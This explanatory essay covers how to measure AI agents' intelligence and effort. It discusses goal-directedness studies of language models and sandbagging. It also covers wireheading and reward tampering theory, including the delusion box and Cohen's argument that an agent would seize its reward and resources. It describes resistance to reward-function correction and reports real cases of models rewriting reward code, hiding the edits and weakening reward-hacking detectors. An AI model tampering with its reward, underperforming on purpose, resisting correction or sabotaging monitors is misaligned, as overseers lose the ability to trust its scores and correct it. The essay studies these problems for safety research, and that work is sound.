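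Researchers who test animals have the same problem. Legg and Hutter, citing the psychologist Euan Macphail (1985), warn that people may design tests around human senses, movements and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A rat that isn't hungry may also seem unable to learn a maze. The experimenter can test it again before its next meal or offer a different food. If the rat then runs straight to the end, it had already learned the maze. If it fails with every food, it probably can't learn the maze, although another reward might have worked.

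The opposite mistake is to pick a standard of success that a subject can meet without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Their own measure avoids this because a bacterium would do badly in most of the environments it includes. But the bored child and the bacteria show that success by an outside standard can understate or overstate ability.

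### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's habits of thought during training, but that the system doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. *AGI safety from first principles* had already suggested that developers should treat the training objective as a tool for shaping an agent's motivations, not as a statement of the goal they want it to have.

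A very simple learning program shows how this can happen. The program stores one number, p, which is its probability of pressing the left lever. At first p is 0.5. Whenever a left press earns a reward, the training rule moves p a tenth of the way towards 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + 0.1\,(1 - p)$$

After one rewarded left press, p is 0.55, after two it is 0.595, and after twenty it is about 0.94. Whenever a right press earns a reward, the rule moves p a tenth of the way towards 0. If the developer switches off the rule after the twenty rewards and moves the prize to the right lever, the program still presses left 94 percent of the time and wins only 6 percent of rounds. Reward produced its behaviour, but nothing in the program represents reward or seeks it.

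With the training rule left on, the program would occasionally press right, earn a reward and eventually switch levers. Because it learns from reward, Alexander and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to it. With the rule off, the program ignores reward, so by the theorem it scores exactly 0 on a symmetric machine. Anyone who wants to score a trained AI system therefore has to say whether the agent is the finished system alone or also includes the process that trains it.

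Turner's critics reply that some systems do aim at reward, including AIXI and some practical programs that plan in a similar way. Another reply is that a system that understood how its developers train it and deliberately aimed at reward might earn slightly more of it than one that had merely picked up good habits. If so, training would strengthen that aim.

These replies limit Turner's claim without refuting it. He argued that training with reward doesn't in general produce a system that wants reward, which allows that it sometimes does. Because either outcome is possible, testers can't assume that a system will care about the reward in a new test just because its developers trained it with rewards.

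### What the prompt changes

A trained language model may have no reward signal when people use it. If a tester adds one, for example by printing "Reward: 1" after each good move, the model might ignore it unless the tester also prompts it to collect as much reward as possible.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the prompt can belong either to the environment or to the agent. If it belongs to the environment, it is part of the first observation, and including it makes the environment more complex. "Collect as much reward as possible" has 34 characters. Even at one bit per character, which is about as far as English can be compressed, adding this sentence would divide the environment's weight by about 17 billion. Nearly all of the model's score would therefore come from environments that contain no explanation of the reward.

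If we instead count the prompt as part of the agent, the same model with a different prompt is a different agent. Suppose a model scores 0.6 when prompted to collect reward, −0.5 when prompted to avoid it, and 0 when prompted to make attractive patterns. Each score is correct for its agent. Someone who wants to know how able the model is would look at the 0.6 and check whether another prompt would raise it.

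### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A model with a clear prompt may still not make a full effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{random result}}$$

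A score of 1 means the model uses its full ability, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated its ability.

Suppose two models each have to build a tall tower, and both reach 17 cm. A test that rewarded height would give them the same score. Random choices would reach 15 cm on average, and the first model could have reached 19 cm with full effort, so its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5. The second could not have done better than 17 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.

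Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, where models type commands to measure and move the blocks. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height, but a model can measure as often as it likes. If one block is 10 cm high and another 9 cm, and a model measures each once, the shorter block will look taller about 23 percent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to about 1 percent.

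To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. For example, they asked it to measure the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that appeared tallest. The result was the tower the model should build if it measured as carefully during the full task as it did when it only had to measure.

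The goal in other tasks was two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the model only had to name the best arrangement. In another, it had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted a fifth of the status reports. The hardest version added unknown heights to these conditions.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though the tasks were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built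 towers that were not the best possible.

Goal-directedness was distinct from success at the task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build, which lowered their goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes in the larger task, but their goal-directedness was very high because they made similar mistakes when doing its parts separately.

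The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take the consistency as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task.

Prompts meant to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation also affected the towers it built. Telling it to "really go for it" improved them, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measured ability would have allowed.

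Language models may do worse as a conversation gets longer, which could also explain the shortfall. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

The shortfall may not always come from a lack of motivation. In one run, the blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm tall. The model correctly worked out that the tallest block should stand alone, with the other two stacked together. Then a random fault made it pick up the wrong block. It put that block down and picked up the right one, but stacked it on the 8.17 cm block, contrary to its plan. The lower of its two towers was therefore 5.10 cm high when it could have been 8.86 cm. This looks more like losing track than not trying. If sticking to a plan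 through a long task is also an ability, the measure still partly confuses ability with motivation.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail because it planned badly, if it does not understand how the parts fit together. In their records, the models nearly always had the right general idea, but in the tasks with two towers, all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model might also have other goals from its training, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly, that conflict with measuring a block many times. The researchers compare this to an animal saving its energy. If so, a model that skips measurements is more like the planner at the levers than an agent without goals.

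The study leaves out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, and the models it tested are now old. Its figures therefore can't be applied to current systems.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate ability from motivation by examining both an agent's behaviour and the model's internal activity. It first tests the agent's ability, because consistent failure may only mean that a task is too hard. It then changes the environment in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant features that resembled goals influenced it. The study also uses probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to test whether information about the goal is present before and after the model reasons. Such information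 would be useful evidence that the model has identified the goal, but it wouldn't prove that the model is trying to achieve it.

### Underperforming on purpose

Testing the parts separately assumes that a model makes a full effort on each part. If it holds back equally on the parts and on the whole task, its estimated ability will be too low and its goal-directedness could come out as 1, so it would look like a weak model trying its best.

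Safety researchers call this sandbagging, and they have found that some language models deliberately gave wrong answers when the material they were given suggested that a high score would have consequences they were meant to avoid. A low score therefore doesn't always reflect what a model can do. These findings usually come from situations that researchers set up to provoke the behaviour, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary tests.

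A badly designed score can also encourage an agent to hold back even if it does want the reward. Schaul and colleagues considered measuring intelligence by how much an agent improves between its early and later attempts. An agent that honestly improved from 40 to 80 points would get 40, while one that could score 80 from the start but deliberately scored 0 at first would get 80. They propose an unscored learning phase followed by a scored evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't switch back, so it gains nothing by playing badly in either phase.

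This solves the problem for agents that want a high score, but it has no effect on an agent that would prefer a low score in the evaluation phase, perhaps because of what people will do with the result.

### How to find a system's maximum ability

A test of maximum ability would have to try different prompts, incentives and kinds of training, and take the best result. If the methods are m₁, m₂ and so on, a first attempt at a definition would be

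$$\text{ability} = \max\,(\text{score with } m_1,\ \text{score with } m_2,\ \dots)$$

A method meant to reveal an ability can instead supply it. Any program that can copy would score well if the prompt contained all the answers. Training can have the same effect on a larger scale, because enough practice can teach a system something it couldn't do before. The tester therefore has to limit the help and use problems that it doesn't cover.

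The amount of training a system needs helps show whether it already had an ability. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of algebra problems. After training on twenty worked examples, it solves 90 percent of a thousand new problems, including kinds that weren't in the examples. It probably knew the algebra already, since twenty examples could hardly have taught it so much. If it needed a hundred thousand examples and still failed on unfamiliar kinds of problem, the training probably taught it whatever it can now do.

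Scores below chance can also reveal ability, since someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the right ones. A subject that understood this and wanted to hide its ability would answer at random. Its answers would then be no different from those of someone who knew nothing, and taking the absolute value of its score would not reveal its ability.

A system's score proves only that it has at least a certain ability, because it may fail at tasks it is able to do. If several very different methods all lead to about the same score, it is reasonable to think that the score is close to the maximum, though an untried method might still raise it.

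The methods can be tested on a model with a known hidden ability. A developer trains the model to solve certain problems only when the prompt contains a password, then gives the model, but not the password, to a second team. If the team's methods recover the full ability, that is evidence that they work. If they recover only half, the team's other estimates may also be much too low. But this model isn't choosing how to respond to its testers, and a model that was might resist the same methods.

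## What the score means when an agent can change its own reward

An agent that hides its ability gets a score that is too low, while one that takes control of its own reward can get a score that is far too high. In wireheading, also called reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. In reward hacking, the agent leaves that process alone but satisfies only the letter of the scoring rule. For example, a pupil who alters the marks in the teacher's book is tampering, while one who fills an essay with long words because the teacher gives marks for them is hacking. The theory of wireheading is older than the trained AI systems that developers have caught cheating on tasks.

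### The rats and the lever

The idea goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They ran fine wires into the brains of rats and gave each rat a lever that sent a brief current down the wire. When the wire ended in certain places, especially the septal area, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, some hungry rats kept pressing and neglected their food. Science-fiction writers called people who stimulated their own brains this way wireheads. AI researchers borrowed the word and still cite the experiment, for example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*.

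Wireheading in rats is only loosely comparable to wireheading in AI, because experimenters implanted the wire and the rat only had to press a lever. An AI agent has to find its own way to change its reward. This may take considerable skill, which makes the agent's score hard to interpret.

### Legg and Hutter's concession

Legg and Hutter concede that their framework would be meaningless if an agent had complete control over its reward. They say this while answering another objection, that no real universe would keep an agent's total reward below 1. They reply that the universe doesn't define rewards for particular agents. People interpret events as good or bad internally. A hot stove hurts because of the person's nerves, so perhaps reward belongs inside the agent.

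Suppose every agent had an extra button that set its reward to the maximum. Pressing it would be the best policy in every environment, so a one-line program that always pressed it would tie with AIXI, and no agent could score higher. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human equivalent of pressing the button might be taking drugs.

Legg and Hutter say a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity, they fold the goal system into the environment. This is harmless in the mathematical model, because the environment is a mathematical rule and the agent can affect it only in ways the rule allows. In a laboratory, the goal system might consist of a camera, a program and some computer memory, and a capable agent might be able to alter any of them, even if the framework treats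 the goal system as separate.

### Sixty against ninety

Suppose a robot has 100 steps in which to sort parcels. A camera photographs the sorting table, a scoring program turns each picture into a reward between 0 and 1, and the computer stores the reward in its memory. An honest robot earns 0.6 a step, for a total of 60. A second robot earns nothing for 10 steps while it gains control of the memory, then records a reward of 1.0 in each of the remaining 90 steps. Its total is 90, and it hasn't sorted a single parcel. (Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward requires dividing both totals by 100, which gives 0.6 and 0.9 and leaves the order unchanged.)

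If the test lasts T steps and the takeover uses up k of them, tampering pays when

$$T - k > 0.6\,T, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k < 0.4\,T$$

The second robot scores higher in a 100-step test if it gains control in fewer than 40 steps, and in a 1,000-step test if it does so in fewer than 400. The timing of the rewards matters too. If the largest possible reward is a half in the first step, a quarter in the second, and so on, only 1/1,024 of the possible total is left after the takeover. Unless the robot can also raise the limit on each step's reward, it gets at most about 0.001, while the honest robot gets 0.6.

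It's hard to call this a fault in the agent, because an agent's goal in this framework is to get as much reward as possible, and the second robot did that. It also showed ability, since breaking into a computer's memory may well be harder than sorting parcels. *Delusion Box*, a short encyclopedia-style entry, credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI itself would find ways to control its reward channel.

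The environment has no formal flaw either. An environment is a rule that issues rewards, and this one gives 1.0 per step to any robot that controls the memory. The second robot found the best policy for it. The tester meant to build an environment that rewarded sorting, but built this one instead.

The tester could ignore the recorded reward and count sorted parcels instead. The honest robot would then still score 60, and the second would score 0. This is the right score for anyone who wants parcels sorted, but it doesn't measure the second robot's skill, much as the lever test didn't measure the skill of the planner who wanted the other lever. The recorded 90 is good evidence that the second robot can get reward but no evidence that it can sort parcels, and most of the trouble comes from treating it as evidence of both.

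### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examine which kinds of agent would tamper with their own inputs if they could. They give each agent a "delusion box", an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent sends out an action, which affects the world, and a small program. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends back. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent may replace it with any other program, and doing so does not itself affect the world outside the box.

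The paper considers four agents in this situation. All are idealised planners modelled on AIXI, and they differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward for honest behaviour if it does. Using the box is worth at least p, because it pays 1 if the box is there and can't pay less than 0 if it isn't. Honest behaviour is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), if we generously assume that it earns full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

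$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.6 switches by the time it is about 71 percent sure. One that averages 0.9 might wait until it is 91 percent sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and each step of delay halves that value. It can still fool itself even though nobody sends it a reward, because it judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone, and the box can fake those. Suppose it has to fetch a parcel from another building. The trip takes 10 steps, but the box can show it a convincing sequence of pictures in 3. Finishing 7 steps earlier makes the fake worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that it has one.

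The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Because the world is hard to predict, the agent programs the box to produce monotonous observations and predicts those.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it knows that it has a box and that eight worlds with boxes are still possible. If it uses the box to make every observation a zero, all eight remain possible, because the zeros came from its own program. Three well-chosen yes-or-no observations of the real world could narrow the eight down to one. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't consistently use the box, and that it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended.

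They also compare the three agents that use the box with people who take drugs. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", and Hibbard agrees in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is the most fragile. Hibbard notes in his later book that it depends partly on the box being unable to produce random observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that randomness is a problem because this type of agent looks for observations it can't predict. A fair coin gives it one bit of surprise per toss forever, while a weather report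 it can predict 90 percent of the time gives it only about half a bit, so it prefers to watch the coin. A later version seeks information about which world it is in, so it stops valuing the tosses once it knows the coin is fair.

Even the improved version is a limited remedy. It fixes the agent by removing every goal except knowledge, so the agent would sort parcels only if it learned something from sorting them. It also doesn't fix the measure, which would give such an agent a poor score in any environment where the actions that earn reward differ from those that yield knowledge.

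### When tampering turns into self-defence

An agent that has a delusion box and faces no threats can receive full reward indefinitely. Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent part of the world it acts on. They also define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program intact.

In a simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent can turn into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report zero. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its program stays unchanged. This gives it the same utility function as the survival agent, so the two behave identically when they have full knowledge of the world. Total reward then measures how long the agent can keep anyone from changing it, rather than its success at any task the tester set.

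The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because faking its observations leaves it unable to see danger. Ring and Orseau think it might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar conflict, since learning about threats means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, but that alone doesn't meet its goal, so it keeps exploring.

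The survival agent may stop exploring. Suppose that in one possible world, an action deletes the agent's program for one step. Once the agent assigns that world a high enough probability, it never tries the action again, so it would never learn if the action later became harmless.

### Would a capable agent find the shortcut?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover such a shortcut by ordinary reasoning. Cohen restates and defends their premises in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

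The parcel robot can illustrate the argument. So far, every well-sorted table has led to a high number in memory and a high reward. Two explanations fit these facts equally well. One is that the reward comes from sorted parcels, and the other is that it comes from the number in memory. Honest work will never distinguish them, but the robot can do so by changing the number once while the table is a mess. Cohen's six assumptions, applied to this case, are:

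1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so the robot will think of both explanations.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them, so it will run the test if the test is worth running.
3. It isn't strongly biased from the start against the explanation that involves the memory.
4. The test is cheap, whichever explanation is true.
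5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Here, that means taking lasting control of the reward.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win, so people who try to stop it will probably fail.

Suppose the robot earns 0.6 a step, assigns a 10 percent probability to the memory explanation, and would lose one step's reward by testing it. If the explanation is right, the robot can gain an extra 0.4 in every later step. With 999 steps left after the test, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40, compared with the 0.6 lost. With only 9 steps left, the test isn't worth running because the expected gain is 0.36, which is less than the 0.6 lost.

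In this argument, an agent that gives itself the maximum reward still has a reason to acquire more resources. Someone might take back control, or the hardware might fail, and more resources could always make these risks a little smaller. According to the University of Oxford's account of the paper, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter say that deploying such an agent is probably incompatible with human survival.

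### Which premises critics deny

Turner argues that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, which challenges the whole chain. Cohen addresses this under his first assumption. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must test ideas about what earns reward and then act on the best one. Cohen says this amounts to deliberately pursuing reward, and that an agent that learned to do so in games would find it useful elsewhere.

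Cohen's example shows that a good player must pay attention to the score, but not that the player would rather edit the score than play. People also use a game's score to learn what the game is about, and most would see little point in typing in a higher one. A monk may believe that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares only about the drug. But an agent that doesn't want reward may still try to control the reward process, to prevent further training from changing what it does want.

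Cohen accepts that the third assumption is doubtful for agents in small artificial worlds. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and wins are rewarded. The alternative explanation has to describe a planet, a computer and a particular memory cell. If that takes even 30 more bits, an agent that favours simplicity in Legg and Hutter's way will initially consider it about a billion times less likely. A robot that already has a detailed model of cameras and computers needs far fewer extra bits. Cohen expects most advanced agents to be like the robot, because most valuable work takes place in the real world.

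Other assumptions may not hold for some designs. The second fails if an agent never runs the test, which may happen if it is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions or stays close to what people would do. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about the near future, because it has too little to gain from the test to run it. Cohen has also designed an agent that is meant to make the fifth fail. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, and tripwires end the session if the seal is in danger. He doubts that many developers would accept these restrictions voluntarily. The sixth assumption fails if AI never becomes capable enough to outwit the people in charge of it.

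The six assumptions give stronger support to the claim that an agent would interfere with its reward than to the claim that everyone would die. The second claim also requires that even the last tiny gain in security is always worth pursuing for the agent, however much it harms everyone else. Cohen's figure of more than 35 percent for the risk of catastrophe rests on his own deliberately optimistic estimates. The probabilities he gives for the various ways people could survive add up to at most 61 percent.

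The premises are useful to testers even if they reject the conclusion. A recorded reward is most trustworthy when the test is short, the world is small and the agent can't reach the system that records its reward. Legg and Veness's tiny BF programs meet these conditions fairly well, but a long task on a computer connected to the internet doesn't.

### Judging plans by a fixed utility function

Most remedies change what the agent uses to judge its plans. To compare them, suppose a third robot spends 10 steps making a picture of a perfectly sorted table and taping it over the camera. The scoring program then gives it 1.0 for each of the remaining 90 steps.

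| What the robot does | Recorded reward | Original scoring program applied to the pictures | Sorting actually done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts parcels | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Takes over the memory | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapes a picture over the camera | 90 | 90 | 0 |

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent judges plans by the first column of numbers, so it prefers either kind of tampering to honest work. In 2011 the philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed agents that he called observation-utility maximizers, which judge plans by something like the second. The difference is a single term in the formula for choosing an action a:

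$$\text{reward agent:}\quad \max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m)$$

$$\text{Dewey's agent:}\quad \max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(h)$$

Here h is a possible history of everything the agent will do and observe, P is the agent's estimate of how likely that history is, and U is a utility function that the agent already has. The reward agent adds up the rewards in the history, however they got there, while Dewey's agent applies U to the whole history. If Dewey's agent considers a plan to take over the memory, it predicts pictures of an unsorted table, gives the plan a 0 and rejects it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of their world, contrasts this design with the many attempts to stop a reward agent from wireheading. According to the paper, the reward agent works against each of those attempts, but "the problem vanishes" with Dewey's design.

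That is true of the second robot's kind of tampering, but the third robot's plan still gets 90. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a utility function over observations, and it uses the delusion box. In principle Dewey's agent can do better than theirs, because a history also records the agent's actions. Its designers could write a U that gives no credit for any picture taken after the robot puts tape on the camera, but they would have to anticipate every other way to fool a camera as well.

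Designers may also be unable to write down U at all. Dewey lets the agent learn it, by starting with many candidate utility functions and using evidence to decide which are likely:

$$\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

If the evidence comes from what people seem to want, the agent may try to change what they want. *Embedded Agency* considers a drug that would make people care only about taking more of it. An agent that had to satisfy human preferences might hand out the drug, because drugged people are easier to satisfy. *Embedded Agency* concludes that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked", and calls for a stable way to refer to human values that gives the agent no reason to tamper with them.

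Dewey's proposal therefore fixes part of the agent but leaves the measure unchanged, and the fix lowers the agent's score. A robot that refuses to take over the memory gets a recorded reward of 60, so a measure that adds up recorded reward will rank it below the robot that got 90. The measure has to be fixed too, or the better-behaved agent will look less intelligent.

### Using today's reward function for tomorrow

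Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for similar protection within reinforcement learning. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns situations into rewards, from tampering with the information that goes into it. For the first kind they propose what Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. When the agent makes a plan at step k, it judges every future situation s by the reward function in force at step k:

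$$\text{ordinary agent:}\quad \sum_{t \ge k} R_t(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-RF agent:}\quad \sum_{t \ge k} R_k(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot could rewrite its scoring program so that an empty table earned 1.0. An ordinary agent would favor the change because it evaluates the future using the new program's higher scores. A current-RF agent uses its present program, which gives an empty table 0, so it sees no benefit in the change. Similarly, a man might decline a pill that would make him enjoy burnt toast because he doesn't now want a lifetime of eating it.

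The method can lead an agent to resist its designers when they try to correct a mistake in its reward function. If the agent expects to act on whatever reward function it has in the future, then nearly any change to that function is a loss by the standards of its current one. An agent that plans as if its function will never change has no such reason to resist, but it may plan badly because it ignores changes that will affect its later behaviour.

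Cohen objects that the method solves a largely imaginary problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If such an agent already knows its reward function, the function can be left out of the model, and then the agent can't plan to change it. That doesn't follow for a robot whose model covers the real building it works in, since the computer that stores the reward function is in that building too.

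His other, stronger objection is that a current-RF agent can still control what goes into the function, like the robot that taped a picture over the camera. It might build other machines to secure the high-reward input. Cohen says that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for this second kind of tampering requires the agent to know its environment in advance, and that nobody can write a perfect model of the real world by hand.

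Current-RF optimization, like Dewey's proposal, only partly fixes the agent, but it does suggest a way to fix the measure. A tester can keep a copy of the original scoring program on a computer the agent can't reach, and use that copy to score the run. In the example, the second robot's score would fall from 90 to 0, and the third robot's would stay at 90.

### Scoring the world itself

To catch the third robot, both the agent and the tester need to use the last column of the table, the sorting actually done. Hibbard's model-based utility functions do this for the agent. The agent builds a model of the world from its observations, and its utility depends on the state of the world in that model. If a robot with such a utility function tapes a picture over its camera, its model still represents the real objects as unsorted, so it gains no utility from the picture.

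This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That answers the worry about accuracy, but the designers still have to define "sorted parcels" in terms of a model that the agent built and that they may not be able to read.

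*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a related approach in which the true reward depends on facts that the agent may never observe. One can turn this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by giving the agent, at each step, its own best estimate of the true reward. This keeps the expected total reward the same but changes the agent's regret, a common score that measures how far an agent falls short of one that knew the true environment from the start.

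For example, suppose a robot has to leave a parcel behind one of two doors and never learns which was right. Its expected reward is 0.5, while a robot that knew the right door would get 1, so its regret is 0.5. If we redefine reward as the first robot's own estimate of it, both robots get 0.5 behind either door. The first robot's regret falls to zero, although it picks the right door no more often than before. A tester who wants to know what the agent achieved therefore needs to score the true reward.

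Scoring the actual state of the world fixes the problem for both the agent and the measure, provided the tester can find out what that state is. A person can go and look at the parcels, but checking whether a robot has managed a company well is much harder, and the tester may have to rely on reports the robot could have influenced.

### A more general AIXI

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, generalises AIXI so that it can pursue any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity roughly means that the distant future can change the total utility only slightly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. They generalise AIXI partly because of the argument that pursuing reward would lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators chose.

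General utility functions raise the question of how to value a history that ends. Some of the hypotheses AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. Researchers have sometimes interpreted the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. The question is easy to miss with ordinary rewards, because everything after death counts as zero. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses 1 or 2 in each round and receives that number as its reward, with each round counting half as much as the one before. Choosing 2 also ends the interaction half the time. Always choosing 1 is worth 1 in total, and always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3.

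A general utility function must assign a value to histories that end. If the designers gave such histories a bonus of 1, always choosing 2 would be worth 5/3, and the agent would seek its own termination. An agent with ordinary rewards can do the same if they are all negative, because the zero reward after termination is then an improvement. These choices affect how hard an agent will try to stay switched on, which was the main goal of Ring and Orseau's reward agent once it had its delusion box.

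Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death. They think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and they average with the Choquet integral, which doesn't need an exact probability for every outcome. For ordinary rewards, the integral gives the same values as before.

This work makes it possible to build Dewey's kind of agent into the theory of AIXI, but it doesn't prevent self-deception. The histories consist of actions and perceptions, so a badly chosen utility function will still assign maximum utility to a picture taped over a camera. The work also isn't a new measure of intelligence. A tester could replace total reward in Legg and Hutter's formula with a general utility function, but would have to choose that function for the agent. Using the agent's own utility function would bring back the problem of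 the easily satisfied agent.

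## Cheating on tasks by trained AI systems, and what it does to scores

Nobody has built AIXI or given a real agent a delusion box, but trained AI systems sometimes get high scores without doing the task. Most of the cases below are reward hacking, and a few are wireheading. Researchers often call both "reward hacking" or cheating, so to tell them apart, one has to check whether the system interfered with the scoring process.

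### From a racing boat to edited reward code

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. This was reward hacking, because the game counted the points exactly as its rules said. The score did not measure how well the program raced.

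Denison and colleagues (2024) studied wireheading directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating. Early tasks rewarded flattering the user or echoing the user's politics, and a later one let the model alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models a new task that let them see and edit the code that supposedly calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 runs, and in 7 of those it also changed the code that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 runs. Teaching the models not to flatter made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

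The researchers designed the series to encourage this, so the result shows that a model can progress from flattery to tampering, but not how often that would happen in ordinary training.

Later cases came from ordinary tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, lists several that the testing organisation METR found. Some models used stored answers, which is reward hacking, and some manipulated the timer that measured their performance, which is a form of wireheading.

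In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training and knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and some of its methods changed what the testing program reported. Those methods were closer to wireheading, though the paper calls all the cheating reward hacking. Other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same time. When the researchers asked the model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the software in 12 percent of runs.

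### Three time horizons for one model

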